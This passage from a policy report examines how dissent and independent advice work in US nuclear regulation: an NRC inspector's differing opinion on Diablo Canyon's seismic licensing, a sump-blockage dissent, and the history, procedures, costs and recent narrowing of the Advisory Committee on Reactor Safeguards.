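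Peck could document that he had already tried everything else. He recommended enforcement action in February 2011 and filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in 2012. He thought managers had answered the non-concurrence by explaining why it made no sense to apply the existing licence, instead of showing that PG&E met it. Meanwhile, PG&E had applied for an amendment that would have made the Hosgri evaluation the plant's safe shutdown standard. The NRC asked for a list of the ways the Hosgri analysis departed from the agency's normal criteria, and after seeing it asked PG&E to withdraw the application. Peck told the panel that approving the amendment would have settled many of his concerns.

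The best evidence for Peck's side was that the NRC would not accept the Hosgri methods as the formal standard, yet relied on the Hosgri evaluation to conclude that the plant could keep running. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* makes much the same argument, based partly on internal NRC emails, and concludes that there is "little doubt" he was right.

PG&E saw no conflict with its licence. Its list of studies, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant seismic safety reports*, summarises the 2011 report as finding that a credible maximum earthquake would not exceed the plant's "seismic design basis". That is true if the design basis for any fault includes the Hosgri evaluation, but if the design basis for the three faults is only the safe shutdown earthquake, PG&E's figures exceed it.

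#### The panel and the appeal

The programme manager, Renee Pedersen, sent the DPO to Eric Leeds, director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. She wrote in her memo that he was receiving it "because the DPO takes issue with positions established by your organization". His office then formed the panel.

In late August Pedersen told Peck about two likely panel members. Peck asked whether the panel would include one of his own nominees, as the rules required. He also objected that one of the two worked in the same division as a seismic specialist who, he said, had been largely responsible for the position he was challenging. Pedersen replaced that person with Britt Hill and added a third member, Rudolph Bernhard. Peck pointed out that Hill came from the same division, but said he would accept the panel if the specialist had no part in the review.

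None of the three panel members worked for Leeds. The chair, Michael Case, came from the research office, Hill came from the office for new reactors, and Bernhard came from a regional office. The 2004 rules also called for a fourth member, chosen by the Office of Enforcement, if a DPO involved an enforcement issue. Peck was asking for enforcement action, but the panel had only three members.

Peck also tried to keep the panel from treating the case as a dispute about geology. He told Pedersen that the DPO was "really not about seismic technical issues" and that he assumed all the seismic evaluations were correct. He was asking how the NRC enforces a plant's licence when new information does not fit it.

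The panel asked PG&E for more information and arranged a peer review of it, which helped delay the case well past its 120-day goal. The panel then ruled against Peck, the local newspaper New Times reported. Leeds issued his decision on 29 May 2014, and Peck appealed in June. The EDO, Mark Satorius, met him on 30 July and rejected the appeal on 9 September.

*Regulators reject call for nuke plant shutdown* (Blood, 2014) reports that Satorius found no immediate or significant safety concern. NEI Nuclear Notes (2014), a nuclear industry blog, quotes him as telling Peck that a "compelling basis" for this conclusion was that the two had agreed on it when they met. On methods, the NRC responded that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014). Peck told the same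 newspaper that he had "apparently" misapplied the licence requirements, but added, "I'm still not 100 percent convinced they got it right."

Peck's objection clearly reached Leeds and Satorius, who both had it in writing. It is harder to say how well they resolved it. The agency gave a reasoned answer to his central point when it defended the use of more than one method. But the agreement that Satorius found compelling was about whether the plant was dangerous. Peck could agree that it was not and still believe that it failed to comply with its licence. In *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) described the issues as design control, equipment evaluation and adherence to the operating licence. He wrote that the agency had considered his recommendations carefully.

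His argument was strong on consistency but much weaker as evidence that an earthquake would cause an accident. The agency had to answer the consistency and safety questions with one DPO decision, and the safety question was easier for it to answer.

The file became public unusually fast. The Associated Press had disclosed the DPO in August, and Satorius wanted to publish his decision as soon as he made it. Two weeks before the decision, Pedersen asked Leeds's former office to start checking the documents for release, without waiting for Peck's consent, according to emails released by the NRC. The office saw no need to remove anything. Peck received the decision on the afternoon of 9 September with a choice of full release, release without his name, or no release. He chose to publish, and the complete file was online the next morning. If he had refused, only Pedersen and the EDO could have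 opened it in the agency's document system.

#### Later seismic work

PG&E released a new study of the faults around the plant within an hour of the NRC publishing the file, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*, and both announcements supported the plant's safety. Critics disagreed, and the advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014) told the Senate that the Commission had given PG&E "a pass" after every new seismic discovery. It pointed out that the NRC had once assured the public that the Hosgri fault did not connect to the San Simeon fault and that finding other active faults nearby was essentially impossible.

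Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had already petitioned for a hearing, using Peck's DPO as part of its case. In May 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 to send part of the petition to a licensing board and the safety issues to the EDO, according to Friends of the Earth's *Federal ruling calls future of Diablo into question* (2015). The EDO was still Satorius, who had rejected Peck's appeal.

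PG&E built a new model of the earthquake hazard in 2015, and outside groups have challenged that too. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2025) records that Friends of the Earth and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace were among the groups that petitioned the agency again in March 2024. One of their concerns, as the NRC summarised it, was that the model omitted an inferred offshore thrust fault capable of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, whose position Peck had disputed, handled this petition as well.

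California has its own review panel of state geologists and other specialists. Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*, identified the Hosgri fault as the main source of earthquake hazard at the plant and noted that PG&E had raised its estimate of the fault's slip rate, in line with several peer-reviewed studies. The Independent Peer Review Panel (2026) then asked PG&E to document how a slip rate of about 2.6 millimetres a year would affect the expected shaking.

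This work cannot settle Peck's main question, because he had accepted the seismic figures and disputed how the NRC applied its rules to them. It is more relevant to the staff's answer, which treated the Hosgri evaluation as an upper limit for the other faults. Even there it is only weakly relevant, because a faster slip rate implies that large earthquakes happen more often, but not that the largest one would be stronger.

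### Sump blockage and DPO-2008-001

In October 2008, an NRC employee named Architzel filed an earlier DPO about the process the agency was using to close Generic Safety Issue 191, a problem at many plants. If a pipe carrying reactor coolant breaks, the escaping jet can strip insulation from nearby equipment. The debris can wash down to the sump at the bottom of the containment building and clog its screens, cutting off water that the emergency pumps need to cool the core.

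NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) lists the documents in the case's unusually complete public file. The case also went to Eric Leeds, who appointed the panel in November 2008, received its 12-page report in March 2009 and issued a six-page decision in May. Architzel appealed on 23 June. Leeds sent his views on the appeal to the EDO, Bill Borchardt, in July, and Borchardt issued a 12-page decision in November.

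Architzel was not satisfied with the first decision, but it led to some action. Three days after the appeal, Leeds assigned follow-up work to another manager "as a result of" his decision, and he assigned more in July. An earlier DPO, on the licensing of nuclear fuel facilities, had a similar result. In 2008 the EDO supported the panel and the office director on appeal, but had the staff revisit their licensing guidance and the readiness reviews they carry out before a facility can operate.

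Architzel's DPO did not stop the agency's work on sump blockage either. On the day of the appeal, NRC staff held a public meeting with reactor owners and the industry's trade association to discuss how to resolve the issue.

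## How the reactor safeguards committee writes its letters

Managers decide whether outsiders can read a non-concurrence or a differing professional opinion (DPO), but the law requires the reactor safeguards committee's reports on reactor applications to be public. This requirement resulted from a 1956 letter about the Fermi 1 reactor, which the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), tried to keep private.

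### The Fermi letter

The AEC had taken outside advice on reactor safety since 1947, and it formed the committee in 1953 by merging two earlier groups. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) traces this history for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors. The committee had no statutory basis at first, and the AEC treated its reports as internal papers.

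The company behind Fermi 1 wanted to build a "fast" reactor, in which nothing slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Engineers had little experience with the type. On 29 November 1955, during an experiment on a small fast reactor in Idaho, the EBR-I, part of the core melted within two seconds (Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). A reactor is easier to control if the reaction slows as the core heats up. In some EBR-I experiments the reaction had sped up instead, and nobody was sure why.

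The committee met on 3 June 1956 and sent its letter to the AEC's general manager three days later. The members had found no facts or calculations showing the reactor would be unsafe. But they thought there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that it could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that the missing information would be available before the planned start-up unless the AEC expanded its own research. They asked for experiments to explain the instability in EBR-I, studies of whether the containment could withstand a meltdown, and more effort on a larger test reactor that could serve as a prototype.

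All the members agreed to the letter, but they differed on how likely the experiments were to provide the assurance they wanted. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff at a meeting on 21 June that his own confidence was about 95 percent and that of some colleagues was as low as 50. In a later letter he wrote that his one serious safety argument against a licence was the lack of a prototype. He thought new technologies always produced surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety.

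AEC commissioner Thomas Murray made the letter known when he read its conclusions to a House subcommittee on 29 June while asking for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. Anderson demanded the full text. The AEC sent it on 13 July with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson's staff sent it back the same day. The AEC refused the governor of Michigan's request for a copy, although the head of its licensing division had given one to the company in mid-June.

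On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit, with Murray against. Their staff agreed with the committee that the information was insufficient, but expected the company and the AEC to find the answers in time. By then the company had promised many of the tests the committee wanted, and it would still need a separate licence to operate the reactor. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August. The majority rejected Murray's request to mention the split vote in the press release.

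The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, was less upset by this than Anderson. He told his colleagues that the AEC had "not gone against the advice of the Committee", because it had tied the project to further research, and he called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". He had a point about the permit, which was much easier to defend than the secrecy. The committee had doubted whether the reactor could *operate* safely, and the AEC had put off that decision.

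On 31 August, three labour unions petitioned for a hearing. While preparing for the hearing, the commissioners learned that the company already had the letter, and they released it on 9 October. They told Congress that asking for confidentiality "was a mistake".

The AEC had a reason for generally keeping such reports private. The head of licensing, Harold Price, thought members would write less candidly for the public, and Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good people would refuse to serve if their individual positions might become public. When McCullough polled the members that autumn, they agreed to give Congress the reports it had asked for, but most did not want this to become regular practice. Congress overruled them in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act deals mainly with insurance against nuclear accidents, but it also made the committee a statutory body, required it to review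 every application for a power reactor and made its reports public.

A federal appeals court ruled for the unions in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until it licensed the reactor to operate. The Court did not decide whether Fermi 1 was safe. In dissent, Justice William Douglas objected that once a company has spent millions on construction, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The two-step route that TerraPower chose for Kemmerer rests on the principle the majority upheld.

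The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards withdrew its objections in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962). It wrote that experience with fast reactors in Britain, the Soviet Union and Idaho had removed its reservations, and it supported running Fermi 1 at up to one megawatt of thermal power, 0.5% of the planned full power.

On 5 October 1966, while the reactor was running at higher power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. More than three years later, the committee was still reviewing the company's preparations to restart (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Report on Enrico Fermi 1*, 1969). The accident fits Brooks's warning about trivial details better than it fits the committee's 1956 worry about instability, which was not the cause. The members had also dropped their reservations four years before the accident,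 so it did not prove them right.

### Members, terms and conflicts of interest

Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act define the committee's job, and its charter quotes both. Commissioner Crowell voted to renew the charter in 2024, in *Renewal of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Charter*. Under section 29, the Commission appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. They review safety studies and licence applications referred to them, and advise on the hazards of reactors and on proposed safety standards. Section 182b requires the committee to review each application to build or operate a commercial power reactor or a test reactor. The committee's report must go into the application's record and be available to the public, except for classified parts. NRC regulations also require it to review other kinds of application, such as those for design certifications and licence renewals.

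The government pays the members by the day. The charter put the committee's cost at about $6 million a year, including 27 staff positions, for roughly 10 full committee meetings and 40 subcommittee meetings. The committee has been well below its maximum size for some time. It had ten members in early 2023, and nine members attended the meeting described in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026).

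The committee can recommend candidates, but the commissioners choose the members and can reappoint them any number of times. Emche and colleagues, who interviewed more than 35 people including current and former members, thought about ten members was the right number. They also wanted term limits, a wider mix of backgrounds, and a rule that no single member should dominate a subject. Some of these aims conflict, because a committee of nine or ten that covers everything from metallurgy to digital controls may have only one specialist in a subject, whom the others will find hard to contradict.

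The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sets out its procedures in its *Bylaws* (2026), which the members approved on 6 March 2026. The members elect a chairman by secret ballot for one year, and nobody can serve more than two terms in a row. A chairman who strongly favours one side of a controversial question is supposed to let the vice chairman run that part of the meeting.

Members file financial disclosures and cannot take part in reviewing work they did outside the committee. A member with a conflict of interest can still ask factual questions and correct other people's mistakes, but cannot offer opinions, contribute to the letter or vote on it. The letter must name any member who did not participate. This practice dates back to at least 1962, when the Fermi letter ended with a note that one member, Henry Newson, did not participate. The committee's chairman can waive the restrictions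 for a member after consulting the NRC's lawyers, and the NRC's chairman can waive them for the committee's chairman.

No NRC manager supervises the members, so they are more independent than a DPO panel, but they have less control over what they work on. The committee's executive director is an NRC employee, and the committee can meet only if a designated federal officer, usually the executive director or a delegate, approves the agenda and attends. These officials must keep the committee's work within the law, presidential orders and Commission guidance. The executive director also checks proposed changes to the bylaws for "agency acceptability" before the members discuss them.

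### From subcommittee to signed letter

Most reviews start in a subcommittee, where two members make a quorum. Members question the applicant and the NRC staff, usually in public. They can also meet the staff in private to discuss decisions the agency has not yet made, and they close meetings to protect trade secrets. For Long Mott, the minutes record a plan for the designer, X-energy, to give an overview of the design in open session and discuss its novel features in a closed one. People watching the open session would therefore miss some of the most important technical questions.

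A subcommittee can recommend that the full committee write a letter, but it cannot speak for the committee. A lead member drafts the letter. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *ACRS Member Guidance* (2024) advises that member to be succinct, to start paragraphs with the main point and to avoid copying from the staff's or the applicant's documents. A typical letter is 200 to 350 lines long. Outside consultants can comment only on the draft. NRC staff and the applicant may check it for confidential material and factual errors, but the committee does not want their opinions on the draft's substance.

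The full committee then edits the letter in public. The lead member reads the draft aloud, and the others make their main comments. If the comments are serious, the lead member revises the draft before the committee returns to it. The members then go through the text line by line on a screen, taking informal "soft" votes when they can't settle the wording. Major decisions need a majority of the whole current membership, not just of those present. The guidance describes the editing as "time consuming and arduous". In 2024 the committee usually finished two to four letters per meeting.

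Because the draft is read into the record, anyone with the transcript can compare it with the final letter and see where members softened or sharpened a criticism. Managers, by contrast, draft their answers to staff dissents in private. The committee's public meetings date only from 1973, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) contains more than 1,000 reports going back to September 1957.

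The finished letters follow a standard order:

- an introduction that lists what the committee reviewed and when
- conclusions and recommendations
- background
- discussion of the main safety points
- a summary, which mostly repeats the conclusions
- a sentence saying so, if the committee does not want a reply

The committee addresses its letter reports to the NRC's chairman and less weighty letters to the executive director for operations (EDO). The conclusions usually include a clear verdict. In April 2026, for example, the committee reviewed an industry method for analysing how nuclear fuel could fragment after a pipe break. It gave three technical conclusions and then a fourth, that the staff should issue their safety evaluation.

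### When a member disagrees

A member who disagrees with the committee's conclusions must first make a good-faith effort to persuade the others. If that fails, the member can write added comments and submit them by the Wednesday after the meeting. The committee's staff circulate the comments so that other members can endorse them, then attach them to the letter.

Members were dissenting in public within months of the 1957 law. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) describes a test reactor planned near Sandusky, Ohio, close to a populated area. The operators wanted to test some nuclear fuel until it failed. The committee thought the site could be safe if the operators restricted their experiments, but it worried that they would come under pressure to loosen the restrictions after a few years without an accident.

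Abel Wolman, one of the members, agreed with all of this but recommended against the site. He thought people would probably allow a risky experiment important to national defence, whatever restrictions they had accepted earlier, so the applicant should look for somewhere safer. His remarks take up three paragraphs at the end of the letter, above the chairman's signature. The government still built the reactor near Sandusky.

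Without those paragraphs, a reader would have concluded that the committee preferred another site but could accept this one. The unanimous Fermi letter of the year before did not show how much the members disagreed, and the AEC learned of their disagreement only because Brooks explained it to the staff.

The main drawback is that members have to disagree under their own names, as Libby feared. They can also disagree this way only when the committee writes a letter. If it decides not to, and a member believes this leaves a safety concern unaddressed, that member can write to the Commission or the NRC staff as an individual. The bylaws do not allow the member to use the committee's resources to prepare the technical content.

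### The letter of 19 March 2026

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026) is an unusual letter report because it covers several years of reviews instead of a single application. The committee therefore had no permit to support or oppose. The members discussed the report at meetings in February and March, and their chairman, Gregory Halnon, signed it.

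The first paragraph gives three themes for the discussion: meeting the committee's legal duties, "advancing the Administration's goal of safe nuclear energy deployment", and supporting the NRC's reputation in nuclear safety. The second is a strange aim for a body that exists to give independent safety advice, though it does not show that members softened any technical finding. The next paragraph lists the reviews members drew on, including Kemmerer and Long Mott, and the legal directions they considered, including Executive Order 14300.

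The letter has six conclusions. In the first three, the committee defends its own methods. It writes that it has "embraced" the order's instruction to concentrate on novel and noteworthy safety issues, that it examines the overall safety case while the staff check compliance with the rules in detail, and that it now works alongside the staff instead of waiting for their safety evaluation. In the next two, it writes that applications have varied widely in technical detail and that applicants should submit unusual features for review before they apply. The sixth refers the reader to the body of the letter.

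**Background.** Two short paragraphs recall the 1957 law and the committee's part in reactor licensing since then.

The sharpest criticism is in the lessons on the safety case. The committee asks applicants to show their safety margins openly and to explain any major departure from past practice early on. It reports that some applicants are changing or deleting principal design criteria, the basic safety requirements for a design, with too little technical justification. It writes that for a new design with little operating experience, this can remove layers of protection and make an accident more likely.

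The committee expects reviews of operating licences to need more resources than reviews of construction permits, and perhaps more time, because a permit application can leave much of the analysis for later. It criticises preliminary reports that contain plans but few technical details, because they can look like progress while using up reviewers' time. It also objects to applications that leave important accident analyses in separate documents. It praises several practices, such as marking every change when a design closely follows an earlier one.

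Guidance written for water-cooled reactors needs adapting for other types. Sodium-cooled reactors need more attention to fires and changes in reactivity, while molten salt reactors need more attention to corrosion and freezing. In gas-cooled reactors, the limit may be how well the materials last. Some features can only be tested when the reactor first starts up, so the committee commends the staff for listing at the permit stage all the research an operating licence will need.

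**Path forward and final thoughts.** The committee describes how it will choose what to review and reminds companies that they'll also need trained operators, good maintenance and a strong safety culture. It then argues that its broad mandate helps it find hazards that regulations alone might miss. It adds that it is "not requesting a response to this letter."

That sentence weakens the criticism of deleted design criteria. The committee raised the concern in writing with the NRC's chairman, but it named no applicant and said the agency did not have to answer. A reader cannot tell which designs the committee meant or whether the staff agreed.

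Three weeks later the committee discussed a report from Oklo, a company developing a sodium-cooled reactor, that proposed its own design criteria. According to the minutes, Oklo would delete the usual criteria for electric power and for the intermediate cooling system, and replace the traditional control room with a monitoring room. Walt Kirchner, who led the discussion, thought a review should focus on these changes, but that Oklo had provided too little design information for one. The committee agreed to wait for the application and recommended that the staff meanwhile issue their evaluation with limits and conditions. That was reasonable, since there was no finished design to examine, but the committee had warned in its 2024 guidance that if it finds a problem after the staff have approved such a report, fixing it can delay the licence.

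One member, Robert Martin, attached a page and a half of added comments to the letter about how applicants add up the risk of rare accidents. He supported the letter's conclusions and wanted to go further on one technical point, so his comments were not a dissent.

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and combine the results. Some applicants leave out every sequence below a fixed frequency. Martin objected that many rare sequences with similar consequences can add up to a significant risk. For example, a hundred sequences that each have a one in 10 million chance per year have a combined chance of about one in 100,000 per year, but a cutoff at one in a million would remove all of them.

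He wanted applicants to decide at the start which hazards to exclude, and to give a technical reason for each exclusion. He pointed out that the Commission itself had called for considering all hazards and justifying any left out. A note at the end states that these are his personal views and that the committee did not adopt them.

### What "advisory" means

If the committee wrote that it lacked the information to vouch for a reactor, the NRC could still legally grant the permit, as the AEC did in August 1956. The NRC could not skip the committee's review or keep the unclassified report from the public. But neither section 29 nor section 182b requires it to follow the committee's advice or explain why it did not.

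According to the 2024 guidance, the NRC formally responds to each letter unless the committee has said that it need not. Most of these replies are a matter of practice, but a regulation requires one when the committee recommends that the Commission start writing a new rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1981) gives the Commission 90 days to answer such a recommendation in writing. If the Commission rejects or postpones the recommendation, it must give reasons, and the agency publishes both the recommendation and the answer.

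Prompt replies to the committee can have little substance. In October 2014 the EDO, Mark Satorius, answered a memorandum that the committee's office had sent seven weeks earlier about its review of interim staff guidance. In his reply, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Review of Interim Staff Guidance* (Satorius, 2014), he promised that the staff would remind the offices that write such guidance of an existing agreement with the committee's office.

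The committee can discuss at a later meeting whether a reply deals with its concerns, which it calls reconciliation, and can write again if it is unhappy with the reply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web index, *ACRS 2026 Letter Reports* (2026), has a column for the reply beside the title of each letter, so the public can also compare the two. But there is no appeal, and nobody outside the agency rules on whether a reply was good enough.

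Publication does give the committee's doubts to people who can use them. The unions that challenged Fermi 1 had to file a petition before the AEC released the letter. Today a commissioner, a member of Congress or a local opponent can quote the committee as soon as its report is out. The recent change to mandatory hearings removes one opportunity to quote it. At Kemmerer, the commissioners had the committee's letter before they questioned the staff and the company, but hearings on later applications will take place before the committee's letter is available.

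## What the committee reviews and what its letters change

The Atomic Energy Act requires the reactor safeguards committee to review some reactor applications, and the NRC's own rules require it to review others. Those required by the rules include standard designs that companies want to build at many sites, under NRC's *§ 52.53 Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2007), and renewals, which usually extend an operating reactor's licence by 20 years. The commissioners can also refer a problem to the committee, as they did with the deteriorating concrete at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. The members have chosen other subjects themselves, including vendors' technical reports, draft staff guidance and safety questions common to many plants.

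The compulsory list was once longer. After the 1957 law, the Atomic Energy Commission also sent the committee amendments to permits and licences. In 1962 Congress decided that the committee had to review an amendment only if the Commission thought it advisable. As Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) recount in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, William Kennedy, a General Electric lawyer, asked Congress that year to go further and let the committee skip whole applications. He wanted the committee's members to choose which ones, because the committee might no longer be an effective check on the agency's staff if the staff chose. People who want to narrow the committee's work still disagree about who should choose.

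### Time and money

Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi study energy policy at Columbia University, and Richard Meserve chaired the NRC under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. They interviewed current and former committee members, asked the NRC for data and compared the dates of milestones in licensing cases since 2000. To estimate the delay, they measured the time between the staff's nearly final safety evaluation and the committee's letter.

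| Application | Cases | Average time to the committee's letter | Share of total licensing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit, which approves a location in advance | 6 | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
| Combined construction and operating licence | 8 | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Construction permit | 2 | 3.1 and 1.4 months | 11.3% |

Bowen and colleagues concluded that the committee had added little to licensing times. Their measure leaves out a lot of work, though, because subcommittees often met before the staff finished their draft. The South Texas combined licence took 22 subcommittee meetings. The staff also needed time after each letter to finish their evaluation. For the combined licences, this took an average of 1.8 months in four cases and 6.8 months in the other four, but the difference was unrelated to whether the committee had recommended a change.

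The percentages are also low partly because a combined licence took 85 months on average. A wait of 2.5 months would take up 14 percent of the 18-month limit in Executive Order 14300, so the committee has a good reason to work alongside the staff instead of after them.

The study has less data on costs, because the committee publishes its total spending but not the cost of each review. Dividing total spending by the number of reviews gives a rough average.

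| Fiscal year | Members | Subcommittee meetings | Reports | Total cost | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14 | 61 | 30 | $6.0 million | $200,000 |
| 2017 | 14 | 62 | 29 | $6.3 million | $217,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | 43 | 30 | $5.5 million | $183,000 |
| 2023 | 12 | 47 | 22 | $5.4 million | $245,000 |

The average covers a wide range of work, from a vendor's technical report that may take two meetings to a new reactor design that can take dozens. Dropping one report would not save the NRC $245,000, because 73 percent of the 2023 budget paid for the committee's full-time staff and only 15 percent for its members. But these figures exclude the time that applicants and other NRC staff spend preparing for meetings and answering questions, which Bowen and colleagues think could cost as much as the committee itself, or more.

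### Repeating the staff's work, or catching what they miss

Emche and colleagues based the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's 2023 study on interviews rather than licensing dates, spending more than 100 hours talking to committee members, former commissioners, NRC staff and others. Interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be valuable, but all of them thought it needed to improve, and a majority wanted it to concentrate on fewer, safety-related issues. Their impressions are better evidence of frustration with the committee than of how much time it wasted.

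Emche and colleagues wanted Congress to end the compulsory review of every application, and the Commission to set timelines for the committee and get more involved in choosing its chairman. They wanted applicants to stop paying for the committee's time and for the time NRC staff spend preparing for its meetings. They also wanted members to explain why they were asking a question and tie it to regulation, and the EDO to stop members from badgering people who could not answer on the spot. Explaining questions would save time, but tying each one to a regulation would make it harder to find hazards that the regulations do not cover, and finding those hazards is one of the main reasons for having the committee.

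The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has called the committee's reviews "lengthy" and often redundant. Commissioner Douglas Weaver, who has worked for both the NRC and the industry, said at a public meeting with the committee on 5 June 2026 that people in both saw the reviews as "running the gauntlet" (NRC transcript, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). He complained that the review came at the end, so all of it added to the time needed to get a licence.

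Committee member Craig Harrington conceded part of this. He told the commissioners that until recently the committee had mostly reviewed applications chapter by chapter, as the staff do, and late in the process. Under the approach the committee described in its March letter, members start with the overall safety case. They ask how the plant controls the heat it generates, removes that heat and contains its radioactive material. They then look closely at new fuels, coolants, materials or components. Harrington said this complements the staff's work instead of duplicating it.

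The committee's advice has sometimes made a difference. In 1959 it would not support an organic-cooled reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In a 1966 report it said that emergency planning for accidents had received too little attention, and this observation eventually led to minimum requirements for emergency plans. When it reviewed an early site permit for Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it wanted the staff to be clearer about the danger of explosions from accidents on the river, and the staff then got more information and analysis from the applicant. But Grand Gulf was the only one of the six early site permits on which the committee recommended any action.

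The NuScale reactor, a small water-cooled design, is a stronger example. Between 2016 and 2020 the committee discussed it at 40 meetings and wrote 27 reports. It concluded that the design was safe enough to build, but it wanted to reassess several possible risks later. One was that water containing too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, could reach the core and restart the chain reaction. By the time NuScale applied in 2022 for approval of a more powerful version, it had changed the design to address this risk. The committee had raised the concern in writing before the change, but the staff might have secured the same change without the committee.

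In its report for fiscal year 2023, the committee wrote that the NRC had carried out, or would carry out, about 85 percent of the committee's recommendations in full and the rest in part. The committee made this count itself, and it is a poor measure of how much the letters changed, because the staff can easily follow a recommendation to issue an evaluation they have already written.

At the June meeting, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, asked for an example of the deleted design criteria that the March letter had criticised. Dave Petti, the committee's vice chairman, described a company that had a new technology and no operating experience, but wanted to depart from the technology's accepted standards. The company had also marked all its criteria as proprietary. Petti said the members had serious concerns, but "the staff didn't agree with us". The staff could still refuse later, but Petti thought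 it better to settle the question early. Nieh replied that such departures might sometimes be appropriate.

A second review can also remove demands that don't make a reactor safer, because members do not always want more testing or stricter rules. Petti described another company that had data from four or five older reactors of a different scale from its own design. To follow the NRC's guidance to the letter, it would have had to build an expensive test facility. He thought the staff should use the real data and consider how much safety margin the design had.

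### Section 4(b) and the committee's own filter

Section 4(b) of Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to cut the committee's staffing and functions to the minimum needed to meet its legal duties. The committee is supposed to focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Bowen and colleagues point out that the order does not specify who decides what qualifies.

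Immediately after the order, the committee drew up its own flow chart for deciding what to review. Members check first whether the law requires a review, and then whether the subject is "unique, novel, and noteworthy". One member with the right expertise makes a recommendation and the others discuss it. Previously, every member read a document before they decided whether to review it. The committee has also reduced its subcommittees from nine or ten to three.

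Bailey (2026), the committee's executive director, recorded its decisions on seven documents in *July 2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Full Committee Meeting*. The members chose to review two, asked for a narrower review of a third, and postponed a decision on a fourth until after public comment. They declined to review the other three.

The memo gives very short reasons. Members asked to review a Westinghouse method for analysing pipe breaks because it "addresses a unique, novel, or noteworthy topic", but the memo does not identify the topic. They declined to review draft guidance on how the staff should evaluate risk assessments because it was not novel on its own, although they might want to review an applicant's use of it with a new method. The guidance covers a subject close to the one Robert Martin raised in his added comments in March, when he objected to how some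 applicants leave out rare accidents. It was not public, so outsiders could not check whether the staff had dealt with his concern.

For applications that it must review, the committee still considers the whole safety case. Members check the role of a familiar component but don't usually challenge its technical details. Commissioner David Wright asked whether considering the whole conflicted with concentrating on what is new. Harrington said it could, because a company might use a familiar part in a new way. Concentrating on what is new therefore depends on members recognising a new use before they have studied it in detail.

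### Fewer letters

The committee's chairman, Gregory Halnon, told the commissioners in June 2026 that it was writing fewer letters and holding fewer meetings. He gave no totals, so his account does not show how much of the decline came after the May 2025 order.

The decline began earlier. The committee wrote about 30 reports a year in 2014, 2017 and 2020, but only 22 in 2023, although it had two more members that year than in 2020. Halnon also warned against treating the trend as proof of efficiency, because the committee had finished several large reviews. The number of reports is a poor measure of the depth of each letter. The committee wrote 27 reports about the NuScale design, but later covered five major parts of a 553-page licensing overhaul in a single letter.

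### The rule of November 2026

The NRC started to narrow the committee's work before it changed the regulations. By July 2025 it had approved 89 licence renewals, and the committee had reviewed every one. The agency then exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois from the rule that required this review, citing the executive order. Bowen and colleagues thought that most renewals no longer needed the committee's attention, but that the NRC should change its rule instead of repeatedly exempting itself from it.

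The NRC has now done so. The new rule was due on 21 April 2026, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) schedule. The agency announced it on 12 November and published it in the Federal Register five days later (91 FR 73647). Gayed (2026), an investment writer who welcomes the change, describes the rule's contents in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*.

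| Matter | Earlier practice | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to build or operate a power reactor | Compulsory review | Still compulsory, but confined to safety-significant parts of the reactor |
| Renewals of reactor licences, early site permits and design certifications | Compulsory review | Review only if the Commission asks |
| General safety questions | Members could start their own reviews | The Commission must approve |
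| The NRC's safety research | A broad review every three years | The NRC cuts these reviews |

Renewals account for a small part of the expected savings, though most of the public argument has been about them. Gayed reports that the NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel on each of 85 future renewals, or about 7,400 hours in total. The agency expects to save 73,100 hours, almost ten times as much, by cutting the reviews of its research programme.

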